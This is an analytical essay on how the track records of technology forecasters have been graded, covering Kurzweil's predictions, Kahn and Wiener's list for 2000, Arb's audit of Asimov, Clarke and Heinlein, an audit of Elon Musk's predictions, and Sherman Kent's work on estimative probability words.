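The written rules Armstrong gave the volunteers, reproduced in *Assessing Kurzweil*, were generous in two ways. Graders had to count a prediction as true if it had come true in the United States by 2011, two years late, because Armstrong thought Kurzweil had forced many predictions into a ten-year format. They also had to give full marks for trivial predictions, such as "Computers will get faster".

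Volunteers had to interpret words like "many" or "routinely" as someone in 1999 would have, and give no benefit of the doubt. Armstrong's test was whether a person who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it. A prediction whose meaning became clear only after the event would fail, however well it seemed to fit.

The allowance for lateness covers most of the near misses that Kurzweil called essentially correct, so a dispute about deadlines can't explain why the volunteers' score was half of his. Even without those near misses, Kurzweil gave himself 78%.

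Eighteen people volunteered through LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, and a futurology forum on Reddit. Nine of them sent in grades. Each received the 172 statements in a different random order and graded as many as they liked, from 10 to the full set. The five ratings were true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false.

The nine volunteers gave 531 ratings, about three per statement. Of these, 59% were a clear "true" or "false", so the low score did not come mainly from hesitant graders. One volunteer graded every statement and so supplied almost a third of the ratings, but the result hardly changed when Armstrong weighted the nine volunteers equally. Giving Kurzweil credit for every undecided rating would raise his score from 42% to 54%.

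The Youtopia group graded more harshly, although its instructions were almost the same. Its members could choose which statements to grade, but they couldn't have lowered the score by avoiding the successes, because together they graded every statement except one that the organisers had left off the list. However, only 33 of the 204 ratings were second opinions, so most statements had a single Youtopia grader and a few strict people could have had a large influence. The 12-point difference between the two groups suggests that written rules limit graders' discretion without removing it.

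Armstrong graded more generously than either group. Before recruiting anyone, he had graded ten predictions chosen at random and found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one that he could not classify. The sample is small, but it still counts against Kurzweil's figure. If 86% of the predictions had been true by Armstrong's standards, a random ten would have contained six or fewer true ones only about 4% of the time. Another reader, who required every part of a prediction to be right, counted only one or two of the same ten as true, whereas Armstrong had been willing to call a prediction weakly true when most of it held.

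*Assessing Kurzweil* concludes that Kurzweil was very poor at assessing himself but an acceptable forecaster, since getting even 30% of such specific predictions right seemed far better than chance.

### The predictions for 2019

The 2020 study had many more graders. Its 34 volunteers supplied 3,078 ratings, and 24 of them rated all 105 statements. Half of the ratings were "false", and another 15% were "weakly false". "True" and "weakly true" made up about 12% each.

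Armstrong also changed the grading rules for *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* (2020). He told volunteers to follow their intuition where the wording was ambiguous, and to call a prediction true only if it was true in 2019, with no two-year allowance. The fall from 42% to 24% therefore reflects a stricter deadline and a different group of graders as well as the difficulty of looking further ahead.

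Remote learning and remote meetings became normal for a time in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, after the deadline for Kurzweil's predictions about them. Armstrong told the graders to ignore this. A lenient grader might have called the predictions only one year late, but Kurzweil had described a lasting change driven by technology rather than an emergency measure.

Armstrong used the many ratings per statement to measure how much the graders agreed. He numbered the ratings from 1 for "true" to 5 for "false" and calculated each statement's standard deviation, a measure of spread. The standard deviation would be 0 if everyone agreed, 1.4 if the ratings were spread evenly over the scale, and 2 if half the graders said "true" and half said "false". The average was 0.97, so graders typically differed by about one step.

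The graders agreed perfectly on only five statements, all of which they called false. Most concerned virtual reality, such as a prediction that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eyes. The graders disagreed most, with a standard deviation of 1.7, about a prediction that computing would be "everywhere", so that a student's lack of a computer would rarely be an issue. Some of the disagreement probably came from the words "everywhere" and "rarely", and some from different ideas of who counts as a student.

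Armstrong has suggested grading the 2019 predictions again in 2029 and 2039, which would also test Kurzweil's claim that his vision is right even when his dates are wrong. If he is a decade early, most of the predictions should be true in 2029. If he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does, most should be true in 2039. The score will probably rise in any case, because many of the predictions stay true once they have come true. A later grading would therefore need to record how late each prediction was as well as how many had come true.

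### Luu's 7% and the meaning of "12% true"

Luu chose Wikipedia's list because Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited it alongside the 86% figure. He graded the version that was online when Diamandis wrote, and found 4 correct predictions out of 59. Including a few debatable cases would make it 7 out of 62, or 11%. He left out some statements because he thought they had no clear meaning. One was that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations a second. This was technically true, but he considered it a useless measure of performance.

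Luu grades predictions as written, which makes a large difference when they contain the word "and". Kurzweil predicted that computers with good screens would range in size from rings, pins and credit cards up to a thin book, and graded himself essentially correct. Luu marked Wikipedia's version of this prediction wrong because people were using computers the size of books but not the other three sizes.

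Kurzweil also predicted that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use by 2019. Neural networks are the technology behind modern AI, but genetic algorithms, which improve a program by imitating natural selection, never became nearly as important. Luu graded the prediction as worded and marked it wrong. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* agreed that the half about genetic algorithms had failed, but was still impressed by the foresight, reasoning that people in 1999 would have dismissed the prediction.

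Luu also disputes how Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, interpreted the 2020 ratings. Karnofsky had used Armstrong's studies to call Kurzweil's record something between "mediocre" and "fine". In Luu's account, he took the 2020 study to show that 12% of the predictions were true, but 12% is the share of all ratings that were "true". The share would be 12% if every grader called the same 12 statements in 100 true. It would also be 12% if 12 graders in 100 called every statement true and the rest called none true, in which case no statement would have convinced most graders.

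Luu preferred to average the ratings for each statement. The average rounded to "true" for only 3 of the 105 statements and to "false" for 32. Luu regards any rating other than "true" as a failure, so Kurzweil's score is 3%.

Armstrong published the data, so others could check this. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply on LessWrong, applied four rules to them:

| Rule for calling a statement true | Statements | Share of 105 |
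|---|---|---|
| Average rating below 1.5 | 3 | 3% |
| Median rating is "true" | 6 | 6% |
| Average rating below 2 | 8 | 8% |
| Most common rating is "true" | 14 | 13% |

The check confirms Luu's figure of 3, and he is right that the pooled 12% is not a count of true predictions. But his rule is the strictest of the four. If all 34 people grade a statement, and 29 say "true" and 5 say "false", the average is (29 × 1 + 5 × 5) / 34, or 1.59. The statement fails, although 85% of the graders called it true without reservation. A prediction could therefore fail because five people misread it or had their facts wrong.

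The most common rating has the opposite weakness, because "true" can be the most common even when well under half of the graders chose it. The median is easier to interpret because it is "true" only when more than half did, which happened for six statements. None of these rules gives any credit for "weakly true", which graders chose as often as "true".

Luu also argued, less convincingly, that the pooled share was meaningless because graders had skipped statements as they pleased. Armstrong found that leaving out the four people whose lists had gaps did not change the results to two significant figures. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* left out nine people with substantial gaps and got the same four counts. With so few gaps, the pooled share is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen grader would call a randomly chosen statement true.

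The 2013 ratings are a weaker basis for any such calculation. Luu points out that they amount to only about three complete gradings, and that most people chose to rate fewer than half of the statements.

The reply also rejects his view that anything short of "true" is false. Someone who in 1960 predicted an unlikely event for 2010 that happened in 2011 was wrong in a different way from someone who predicted one for 1965 that still hasn't happened. Armstrong's scale records some of that difference, but counting only perfect predictions does not.

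### Disagreements about facts and about words

Kurzweil's defenders argue that many assessors did not know enough about technology to grade him. An assessor who has never heard of a device may wrongly conclude that it does not exist. This happened to at least one reader of Armstrong's ten-prediction trial, who was about to mark a prediction false but changed the verdict to "true enough" after learning from a linked newspaper article that the systems in question existed.

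Kurzweil can also overestimate how widespread a technology is. He predicted that three-dimensional chips, which stack layers of circuits, would be "commonly used" by 2009, and early in 2010 he wrote that "many if not most" new semiconductors were of this kind. Rennie replied in IEEE Spectrum that they were a niche product, citing a market survey which projected that even in 2015 they would make up about a quarter of the memory market and 6% of the rest.

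By October, Kurzweil had narrowed his claim to say that most chips of two types, image sensors and tiny mechanical devices, were three-dimensional. He also quoted a forecast that three-dimensional chips would make up 6% of the overall market by 2015. The two men were no longer far apart on the facts, but Kurzweil still refused to call the prediction false. Their remaining disagreement was about the meaning of "commonly".

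A rating alone often doesn't show why graders disagreed. In the 2020 study, the most common rating for a statement about cochlear implants, which give some deaf people a sense of hearing, was "true", but the average was only about 2.5 because many graders called it false or weakly false. According to *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, the graders may have had different ideas of what "very effective" and "widely used" meant, or they may not have looked up how many people had implants.

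One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* proposed showing the assessors Kurzweil's arguments and seeing how much their verdicts changed. Kurzweil's self-assessment would not suit this test well, because it argues about the meaning of words as well as reporting facts. A better test would give graders only the facts, such as sales figures and release dates. Graders who then changed their verdicts would have been missing facts, while those who didn't would be reading the prediction differently from Kurzweil.

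The commenter also listed reasons why misunderstandings might work against Kurzweil. Most random statements about the future are false, so a grader who misreads a prediction will usually end up with a claim that failed. Armstrong's rule against giving the benefit of the doubt makes this worse for Kurzweil. Armstrong's defence is that a published prediction is an act of communication, and that if readers could not tell what it meant, it gave them nothing to act on. Rennie argued that a company could have been in trouble if it had launched a product that relied on Kurzweil's forecasts of self-driving cars or widespread speech translation. Kurzweil may deserve credit for what he meant, but the volunteers' stricter reading is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on his next forecast.

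Both sides have also questioned the choice of graders, who were volunteers. A defender of Kurzweil suggested that people are pessimistic to avoid disappointment or ridicule, which would push them towards "false". Luu, who thought the scores too generous, saw no reason to trust the collective judgement of LessWrong readers. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* replies that nearly half of the 2020 graders gave their names, and that anyone can read what many of them have written and judge their competence. None of this establishes which way the volunteers leaned, since people who join a futurology forum could as easily be too generous to a futurist.

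A simple experiment could test whether graders tend to agree with whatever they read. Half of them would see Kurzweil's prediction that a technology would be common, and the other half would see a prediction that it would not. If graders have this bias, the shares calling the two versions true would add up to more than 100%. This bias would have raised Kurzweil's scores.

### How hard were the predictions?

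When readers asked Armstrong how he knew that even 30% was better than chance, he said it was a subjective impression and that there was no decent way to establish a base rate. Random guessing would be too weak a comparison because, as one reader pointed out, anyone can beat it with ordinary knowledge, such as the fact that the Earth will stay in its orbit.

Kurzweil's supporters say he deserves credit for boldness. Luu answers that he would only if his bold predictions were the ones that came true. Luu found that the correct ones tended to be dull. One was that the world economy would keep growing without a collapse, and another concerned cochlear implants, whose use had simply continued its slow rise. To show why he gives no extra credit for boldness, Luu imagines two forecasters. One makes 40 safe predictions and gets 7 right. The other makes the same 40 and adds 22 wild ones that all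 fail, which is bolder but tells people nothing more about the future.

Luu did not sort Kurzweil's failed predictions into safe and wild ones, so he has not shown that Kurzweil fits the example. Others also see more skill in the successes. The prediction for 2019 with the second-highest average accuracy rating was that people would use near-unbreakable encryption, that databases would nonetheless record almost everything they did, and that privacy would remain a major political issue. Armstrong thinks this was far from obvious in 1999. Another reader was impressed by the predictions about software, such as speech recognition and translation apps, many of which had come true only shortly before 2019. He thought Kurzweil's main mistake was expecting too much change in hardware and biology.

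Some verdicts may also look different with time. Luu marked as wrong a prediction that by 2019 computers would be making their own art and music in every field of the arts. Programs that generate pictures and songs have since become ordinary consumer products, so the prediction now looks more like a near miss, though it still missed its date.

Comparing Kurzweil with another forecaster would help to settle the argument, and readers suggested several. One nominated Joseph McMoneagle, who claims to see the future psychically and published a book of dated predictions in 1998. He predicted a cure for most cancers by 2008 and a standard computer memory of 128 megabytes in that year. If Kurzweil could not clearly beat McMoneagle under the same rules, his method would have little to recommend it, but a clear win would show only that he was better than a weak rival.

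Another suggestion was to ask non-experts which of Kurzweil's new predictions they agreed with, then compare the results after ten years. This would test whether he knows things other people do not, although it would still favour the non-experts, because they would be judging ideas he had to think of first. One reader had accidentally done something similar in high school, noting in the margins of the newly published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* whether each prediction seemed right. That copy, if it still existed, was probably at the family home.

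## Audits of other technology forecasts

Researchers and bloggers have audited many other technology forecasters, most of whom never published their own hit rate. The samples include a printed list of 100 predictions, essays by three novelists, the people listed on a Wikipedia page and Elon Musk's public remarks. How an auditor finds predictions can affect the result as much as how strictly they are graded.

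### One hundred predictions for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which drew on five years of work at the Hudson Institute, a think tank. It listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel grade all of them. The list is a nearly ideal sample because Kahn and Wiener had numbered the predictions and given them a common deadline, so Albright did not have to decide which predictions to include or how to divide them.

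In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) describes how Albright graded the forecasts. Eight experts with industrial and academic backgrounds in various sciences independently gave predictions one of five ratings. "Bingo" meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, "Okay" a good one that had come true, "Not Yet" one that might still happen, and "Oops" one that was wrong. "What?" meant that the expert wondered what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright numbered the ratings from 1 to 5, averaged them, and called a prediction accurate if its average was 2 or lower. About 45% of the predictions met that standard.

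As with Luu's averages of the ratings for Kurzweil, a few dissenters can make a prediction fail even if most of the panel accepted it. But if four experts say "Bingo" and four say "Not Yet", the average is exactly 2, and the prediction passes although half the panel thinks it has not happened. The scale combines whether a prediction came true with how impressive it was, so an impressive prediction can pass with more dissent than a less impressive one. Muehlhauser notes that averaging ranked categories is technically improper. He guesses that another method would give much the same overall picture, but he did not have the individual ratings to check.

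The experts differed greatly in how many predictions they accepted. They agreed most about plainly worded predictions, such as the one about direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers, which was also among the four best-rated. They agreed least about vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit or acquiring physical skills. Two of the four worst-rated predictions were about human hibernation. Using eight graders reduces the influence of any one eccentric grader, but it doesn't make a vague prediction clearer.

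Albright also sorted the predictions into nine fields. About 80% of those about computers and communication were correct, while no other field exceeded 50%. He suspected that trends such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had made computing easier to predict. He advises forecasters to look for technologies whose costs keep falling, because lower costs attract more people, who then improve the technology further.

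The explanation is plausible, but Albright proposed it after seeing the results. It also makes the 80% less impressive, because if cheaper chips led to most of the successes, Kahn and Wiener may have been credited many times for one good judgement.

Their confidence is harder to establish. They gave no probability for each prediction, but wrote that a responsible person could be found to argue that each was very likely, and that they themselves would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the predictions to come true. He also considers a milder reading, in which they gave 90 to 95 of the predictions a chance of perhaps 65–90% each.

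He prefers the stronger reading because the book has a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If everything on the main list was more likely than everything on the second list, each of the 100 predictions must have had a chance above 83%. That inference fails if Kahn and Wiener meant only that the second list was less likely on the whole.

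Under the milder reading, Kahn and Wiener should have expected at least 0.9 × 65, or about 58, successes. If the correlation between any two predictions was 0.2, the hit rate had a standard error of about 22 percentage points, so bad luck could easily explain the 13-point shortfall. Under the stronger reading, the standard error is smaller and the shortfall is at least 45 points, or more than three standard errors. That would make them far more overconfident than the untrained people in laboratory studies, who are right about 70–80% of the time when they say they are 90% sure of an answer.

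Kahn and Wiener's skill is harder still to judge, because there is no baseline: nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same 100 innovations were. Kahn and Wiener also denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser thinks this disclaimer applied to the broad scenarios that fill most of the book and not to the list, which they introduced as a set of probable innovations.

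### Three science fiction writers

In 2022 the research firm Arb Research graded predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky commissioned the audit to test a common objection to his argument that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. The objection was that past thinkers had been bad at predicting the future. To test it fairly, he needed forecasters who were not famous for having been right. Karnofsky writes in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he remembered the phrase "Big Three" of science fiction, searched for it and found these three names. He says he did not try another group first and discard it.

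The three men were famous for their stories rather than their predictions, so this sample is much less biased than a list of people famous for their predictions. Some selection bias may remain, since one reader suggested that science fiction takes decades to become a classic, and that books may not become classics if the future they imagined starts to look ridiculous. Asimov was also less of an amateur than Karnofsky's description implies, since newspapers published his articles about the future.

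Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and found the predictions by searching the text and reading. It used workers from MTurk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, which describes an attempt to repeat the grading with a language model, Spicer estimates that the original job took about eight person-weeks, including five to collect data.

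The graders gave a prediction 2 points if it was unambiguously right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was unambiguously wrong. They also rated its difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient statement with no trend behind it. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Karnofsky published the counts for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. The last two columns show how the hit rate depends on the treatment of the middle category.

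| Author | Right | Wrong | Doubtful | Hit rate without doubtful cases | Hit rate with doubtful cases as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were all better at predicting what machines would be able to do than how technology would affect the economy or culture. Excluding doubtful cases, Asimov was right in 73% of his purely technological predictions and 32% of the others. Clarke's figures were 51% and 40%, and Heinlein's were 41% and 19%.

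Arb's spreadsheet for Clarke shows how much work the graders had to do before they could count anything. In a 1986 book about life in 2019, Clarke wrote that the descendants of factory robots would increasingly do more upscale jobs, and named six. Arb graded the jobs separately, marking four right (undersea exploration, heavy construction, crime fighting and nuclear plant inspection) and companionship wrong. The evidence for crime fighting included a robot that Dallas police had used to kill a suspect with explosives. A grader who required the whole sentence to be true would have recorded one miss instead of four hits and a miss.

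Other grading decisions hurt Clarke's score. The same book compares unstable atoms to teenagers in stolen "stratocruisers" and mentions stratocruiser accidents in passing. Arb recorded these remarks as a false prediction of flying cars. In an older book, Clarke had written that surgeons would certainly one day operate on patients a world away. Arb assigned this prediction to 1997 and marked it wrong, noting that remote surgery was "rare and dodgy", although Clarke gave no deadline, so the prediction can't yet have failed.

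Another of the 1986 predictions was that computers that program computers would come on the market and force thousands of programmers to retrain. Arb marked it wrong for 2019. Programs that write code have since become ordinary tools, so at least half of the prediction now seems to have come true late.

Arb checked its raters' answers, published the data and offered $5 for every cell it changed because of a reader's criticism. One reader objected that Arb had accepted Heinlein's 1949 prediction that a continent-wide electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb moved the prediction to the middle category, although the reader thought it was clearly wrong.

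The same reader complained that Arb had marked Heinlein wrong for saying in 1949 that space travel was much less than fifty years away. Sputnik flew eight years later. Arb answered that Heinlein had meant mass travel, because the surrounding text describes an elderly aunt living on the Moon. After finding a copy of the essay, the reader conceded that the context gave this interpretation considerable support. A bounty can correct errors visible in a spreadsheet, but some verdicts depend on source text that the spreadsheet omits.

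### The dispute over "fine"

Karnofsky judged Asimov's record quite impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad. He concluded that the three together might be called mediocre but not hopeless, and that their record looked "fine". Dan Luu, who had graded Kurzweil at 7%, accused Karnofsky of rounding up. Karnofsky did round up a little in his prose, where he wrote that Asimov got "about half" of his predictions right and Heinlein "closer to 35%". His tables give 44% and 32%.

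Luu mainly objects to leaving out the middle category. He drops ambiguous predictions too, but he counts near misses as misses. Arb's published totals combine the two, so applying Luu's method to them gives only a range of success rates. Asimov's would be 44% if all his predictions in the middle category were ambiguous and 35% if all were near misses.

Clarke's middle category contains both near misses and undecidable predictions, and there is little reason to treat them alike. Arb put a prediction there that AI would be "flirting with the beginnings of human-level abilities" in 2019, commenting that this was not right but not totally wrong. It gave the same grade to a claim about the quality of television programmes that it considered essentially unfalsifiable.

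The treatment of doubtful predictions matters most in the smallest groups. Karnofsky's strictest category contains predictions that were difficult, purely technological and clearly dated. In that category, Asimov had five right, one wrong and four doubtful, so his success rate is 83% by Karnofsky's method and could be as low as 50% by Luu's.

Luu also thinks that many of the statements Arb marked right were not predictions. One said that computers' ability to foster human creativity "may well" be used to the full, which no event could have proved false. Others said that an existing trend would become somewhat stronger, and one was mostly a series of questions about how computers might affect professional sport. Arb itself marked Clarke right for saying that people should start worrying about the values of military robots, but called this "almost too vague to mean anything".

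Luu is right about these examples, but a consistent grader would have to remove hedged misses as well. One of the misses that Karnofsky quotes from Clarke begins "One can imagine, perhaps before the end of this century", and describes huge factories extracting metals from the sea. Removing 30 hedged hits from Clarke's record would lower his rate from 47% to 40%. Removing 30 hedged misses too would bring it back to 46%. Luu doesn't report how many of each he found, so the size of this effect is unknown. He accepts that even under stricter rules the three novelists would score significantly higher than the professional futurists he graded.

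Neither man can say what score would count as good. Karnofsky admits that he has no clear benchmark and asks readers to judge the predictions for themselves. He is impressed that Asimov predicted in 1964 that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, and that people would read documents on telephone screens.

The difficulty ratings are a partial substitute for a benchmark. They separate Heinlein from the others much more clearly than the overall success rates do. Leaving out one doubtful case, he got only 1 of his 17 difficult predictions right, while Asimov got 10 of 21 and Clarke 14 of 24. Some of Heinlein's easier successes were predictions that something probably impossible, such as time travel, would not happen. He also predicted both that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and that medicine would have conquered it, so one of the two had to be correct.

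However, the raters judged difficulty after they knew what had happened, and their judgements were not stable. Clarke's 1964 prediction of instant contact between people anywhere on Earth stopped being rated difficult while Karnofsky was writing his article, and he disagreed with the change. Readers differ even more widely about Heinlein's predictions. John C. Wright, in *Robert Heinlein’s Famous Predictions*, finds them "both bold and accurate" on the whole, in reply to a critic who had called them laughably inaccurate.

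In Karnofsky's reading of the audits, people often get 40–50% of their interesting predictions right but sometimes present them with far too much confidence. He would therefore separate whether Kahn and Wiener were overconfident from whether they could foresee anything. The distinction is useful, but the similar percentages are partly a coincidence of grading rules. In Albright's 45%, "Not Yet" counts as a failure, whereas Karnofsky's 44% for Asimov excludes near misses. Karnofsky also mentions two papers with overall accuracy rates of 76% and 37%, which he found difficult to interpret without knowing how hard the predictions were.

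The two also disagree about what the novelists' record implies for forecasts of advanced AI. Karnofsky argues that current forecasters put in much more work than the novelists, who were mostly guessing, and that even a record like theirs would be good enough to justify taking the forecasts seriously. Luu replies that the hit rate for vague statements is a poor guide to the rate for precise ones, and that putting a probability on a guess does not make it better informed. Arb's data can't settle the disagreement, because the novelists gave no probabilities and seldom named a measurable threshold. But the data are evidence against the view that thoughtful people who look several decades ahead are nearly always wrong.

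### Luu's audit of Wikipedia's futurists

Luu's own audit began with people instead of texts, and he took them from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists so that he would not be choosing the forecasters himself. Of the 14 people he names from the list, he left out six, some because he found few predictions by them and the physicist Stephen Hawking because his were mostly too far in the future to grade. Only three of the other eight received a usable percentage.

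| Forecaster | Material | Luu's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick Dixon | *Futurewise* (1998) | 10% |
| Ray Kurzweil | Wikipedia's list of his predictions | 7% |
| Michio Kaku | Roughly the first half of *Visions* (1997) | 3% |
| Jacque Fresco | *Looking Forward* (1969) | Mostly not yet due; none of the rest right |
| Gerard K. O'Neill | Two books from the early 1980s | Mostly not yet due; none of the rest right |
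| Buckminster Fuller | One interview | Too few to rate; none right |
| John Naisbitt | *Megatrends* | Too vague to score |
| Alvin Toffler | *Future Shock* (1970) | Mostly too vague to score |

The percentages rest on less material than a reader might assume. Luu read Kaku's book from the beginning to somewhere in the middle, so he could not pick out the worst passages. He says that the 3% would become 6% if he gave one prediction full credit instead of half. Those figures fit a total of only 16 to 18 predictions, with the extra half point accounting for the difference. He did not count statements that something "may" happen, the same rule he wanted Arb to follow.

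Strict rules also leave out some of what a forecaster got right. Naisbitt predicted trends by measuring how much space newspapers gave to different subjects. Luu found one concrete prediction in the part of the book he read, and it was wrong. Yet he thought Naisbitt's general picture, including the shift from an industrial to an information society, was closer to the truth than almost anyone else's on the list. This impression is weak evidence, because vague predictions are easier to fit to events, but it shows how misleading a score of 0% based on one prediction would be.

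A hit rate also doesn't reflect a forecaster's reasons, which matter to someone deciding whether to trust the next prediction. Dixon predicted that people who cared about their data would back it up online, and they did. He argued that copying a hard disk would take thousands of floppy disks, although much larger portable disks were already common. He also said that software would always have bugs because programmers would be too busy rewriting it for new computers. Luu gave Dixon credit when a prediction came true for the wrong reason, so the 10% hit rate is generous in this respect.

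Luu also wanted to study forecasters who had done well, but the Wikipedia list had given him none, so he chose a comparison group from memory. The group included the software engineer Steve Yegge, the economist Bryan Caplan, and the people who led Microsoft in the 1990s. The Microsoft memos impressed him with their detailed understanding of how the internet would develop, but they contained no timelines he could grade.

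Yegge published nine gradable predictions in 2004, mostly about the following five to ten years. Luu gave him 4.5 out of 9, or 50%, for the predictions as written. With credit for getting the direction right, the score rose to between 7 and 8 out of 9, or 78–89%, depending on how much partial credit one prediction deserved. Only the 50% is comparable with the futurists' scores, because Luu graded them as written too. Yegge thought readers of Luu's assessment had been too generous and gave himself a lower mark.

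Luu concludes that accurate forecasters know their subject in depth and examine their past mistakes, while the futurists applied a few big ideas to subjects they barely understood. His examples support this, but the comparison is too uneven to establish it. Luu picked Yegge because he remembered him as accurate, and Yegge was writing about his own industry over a fairly short period. Luu answers that Yegge kept being right after Luu first noticed him, and that the futurists' short-range predictions were also right far less than 50% of the time. These are reasonable replies to the concerns about selection and time span. But Luu graded all the predictions himself, knowing who had made them, and no one else has checked his grades. It would be fairer to choose engineers and futurists by a fixed rule, remove the names from their predictions, and have several people grade both sets.

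### Searching for Elon Musk's predictions

Musk has published no list of predictions, so an auditor has to search for them. Greenberg and Travis M. did this in *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?* for Clearer Thinking, a website that offers tools for better reasoning. They searched his posts on X for words such as "predict", "forecast" and "will", used Google to find news stories and interviews, and asked OpenAI's Deep Research tool for as many predictions as it could find. They then checked each result by hand.

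An audit of Elon Musk's predictions covered those with a stated or implied deadline that had passed. It excluded trivial predictions and those Musk could easily make come true himself, such as an announcement by Tesla. Of the remaining 43 predictions, 7 (16%) came true on time, including 2 of the 17 about cars and 2 of the 10 about SpaceX.

Musk wrote in 2024 that he generally aims for the date by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, so that half of his predictions should be late and half early. By that standard, 16% is very low. Greenberg and Travis M. chose to treat his dates as sincere predictions, though defenders may say he uses them to motivate staff or promote products.

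The search could have produced some of the gap. Musk missing a deadline makes a better news story than Musk meeting one, so his failures may be easier to find. Deep Research has the same problem if it relies on what has been written online. Its prompt included an instruction to search without bias, but it can't find predictions that nobody reported. Greenberg and Travis M. acknowledge this risk. They published a preliminary version that thousands of people saw, and the corrections they received did not meaningfully change the result.

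If the search missed only successes, it would have to have missed 29 of them for Musk's true success rate to be 50% (36 out of 72). Every missed failure would require another missed success. A skewed search therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though it could explain part of it. The 43 predictions are also not independent, since a delay in one project can make several of them fail.

The exclusion rules make little difference to the result. Greenberg and Travis M. list seven statements that they removed because they lacked a deadline or could not be checked, and judge that two of them came true. Adding all seven back would give 9 correct out of 50, or 18%. Implied deadlines leave more room for argument. In 2012 Musk said that China's property crisis would "explode" and that the country couldn't hide it "for much longer". A severe crisis did begin in 2021. Musk never said how long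 he meant, so the verdict depends on whether nine years counts as "much longer".

### Forecasts from many sources

Musk's failed forecasts, like many of Kurzweil's, were too optimistic about timing. Studies that pool forecasts from many sources can test whether other forecasters share this optimism. In 2012 Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consultancy, completed such a study for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the study found that a forecast's method and time horizon mattered more than most of its other features; forecasts that extrapolated measured trends were more accurate about timing than those based on opinion.

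*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes and found that only method and time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Mullins co-wrote the paper, so it is not fully independent confirmation. An attribute that fails a significance test may still matter, especially if few forecasts in the sample have it.

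Fye and colleagues found no general optimism about timing, as forecasters were as likely to overestimate how long an event would take as to underestimate it. One explanation is that people who become famous for predictions are more optimistic than people who write ordinary technical forecasts.

Another possible explanation is that researchers can calculate an exact error in years only for events that have happened. If someone predicted in 1990 that commercial fusion power would arrive by 2010, the forecast is already far too optimistic, but its final error is unknown. Comparing only completed events would leave out such cases and make forecasters look more balanced than they were.

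Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, as in Albright's study. Fye and colleagues could not explain the difference from their data. Falling chip prices are an obvious possible explanation for computers, but testing it would require comparing computer forecasts with forecasts about other technologies whose costs fell at a similar rate.

Forecasts from government documents needed more interpretation than others before the researchers could extract anything measurable, but they had similar success rates. A grader who supplies a missing date or threshold helps decide whether the forecast came true. Mullins's report warned forecasters against leaving out dates, measures and testable events.

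## Studies of vague wording, hindsight and expert judgement

A grader can easily see that a forecast lacks a date or a threshold. It is harder to notice that two people have interpreted "likely" differently, or that a forecaster's memory of a prediction has changed since the event. Psychologists have measured both problems, and two large studies of political forecasts have tested how well experts do when other people grade their forecasts.

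### How likely is "likely"?

In a March 1951 estimate, the US intelligence community described a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year as "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who served on the CIA board that oversaw such estimates, describes in *Words of Estimative Probability* how a senior State Department official later asked him what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

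Kent then asked the other board members the same question. One had meant odds of 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest something in between. They had all worked on the text and approved it without noticing that they disagreed. The estimate was the twenty-ninth in a series, and Kent began to wonder whether they had also missed disagreements in the first twenty-eight.

No attack came in 1951. A forecast of 20% would therefore earn a Brier score of 0.04 and a forecast of 80% would earn 0.64, so a grader could count the same sentence as either a success or a failure for the board.

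Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the meanings of such words. They began with eleven phrases, decided that intelligence data could not support such fine distinctions, and settled on five. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12. They wanted writers to reserve "possible" for events whose likelihood nobody could estimate. Some colleagues laughed. Others, whom Kent called "poets", objected that the definitions gave language a false precision and that many readers would still miss the intended meaning. Kent eventually dropped the idea of printing the table in the back of every estimate. Wark later reported in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* that survey respondents broadly agreed about "probable" and some equivalents but disagreed about much of the rest.

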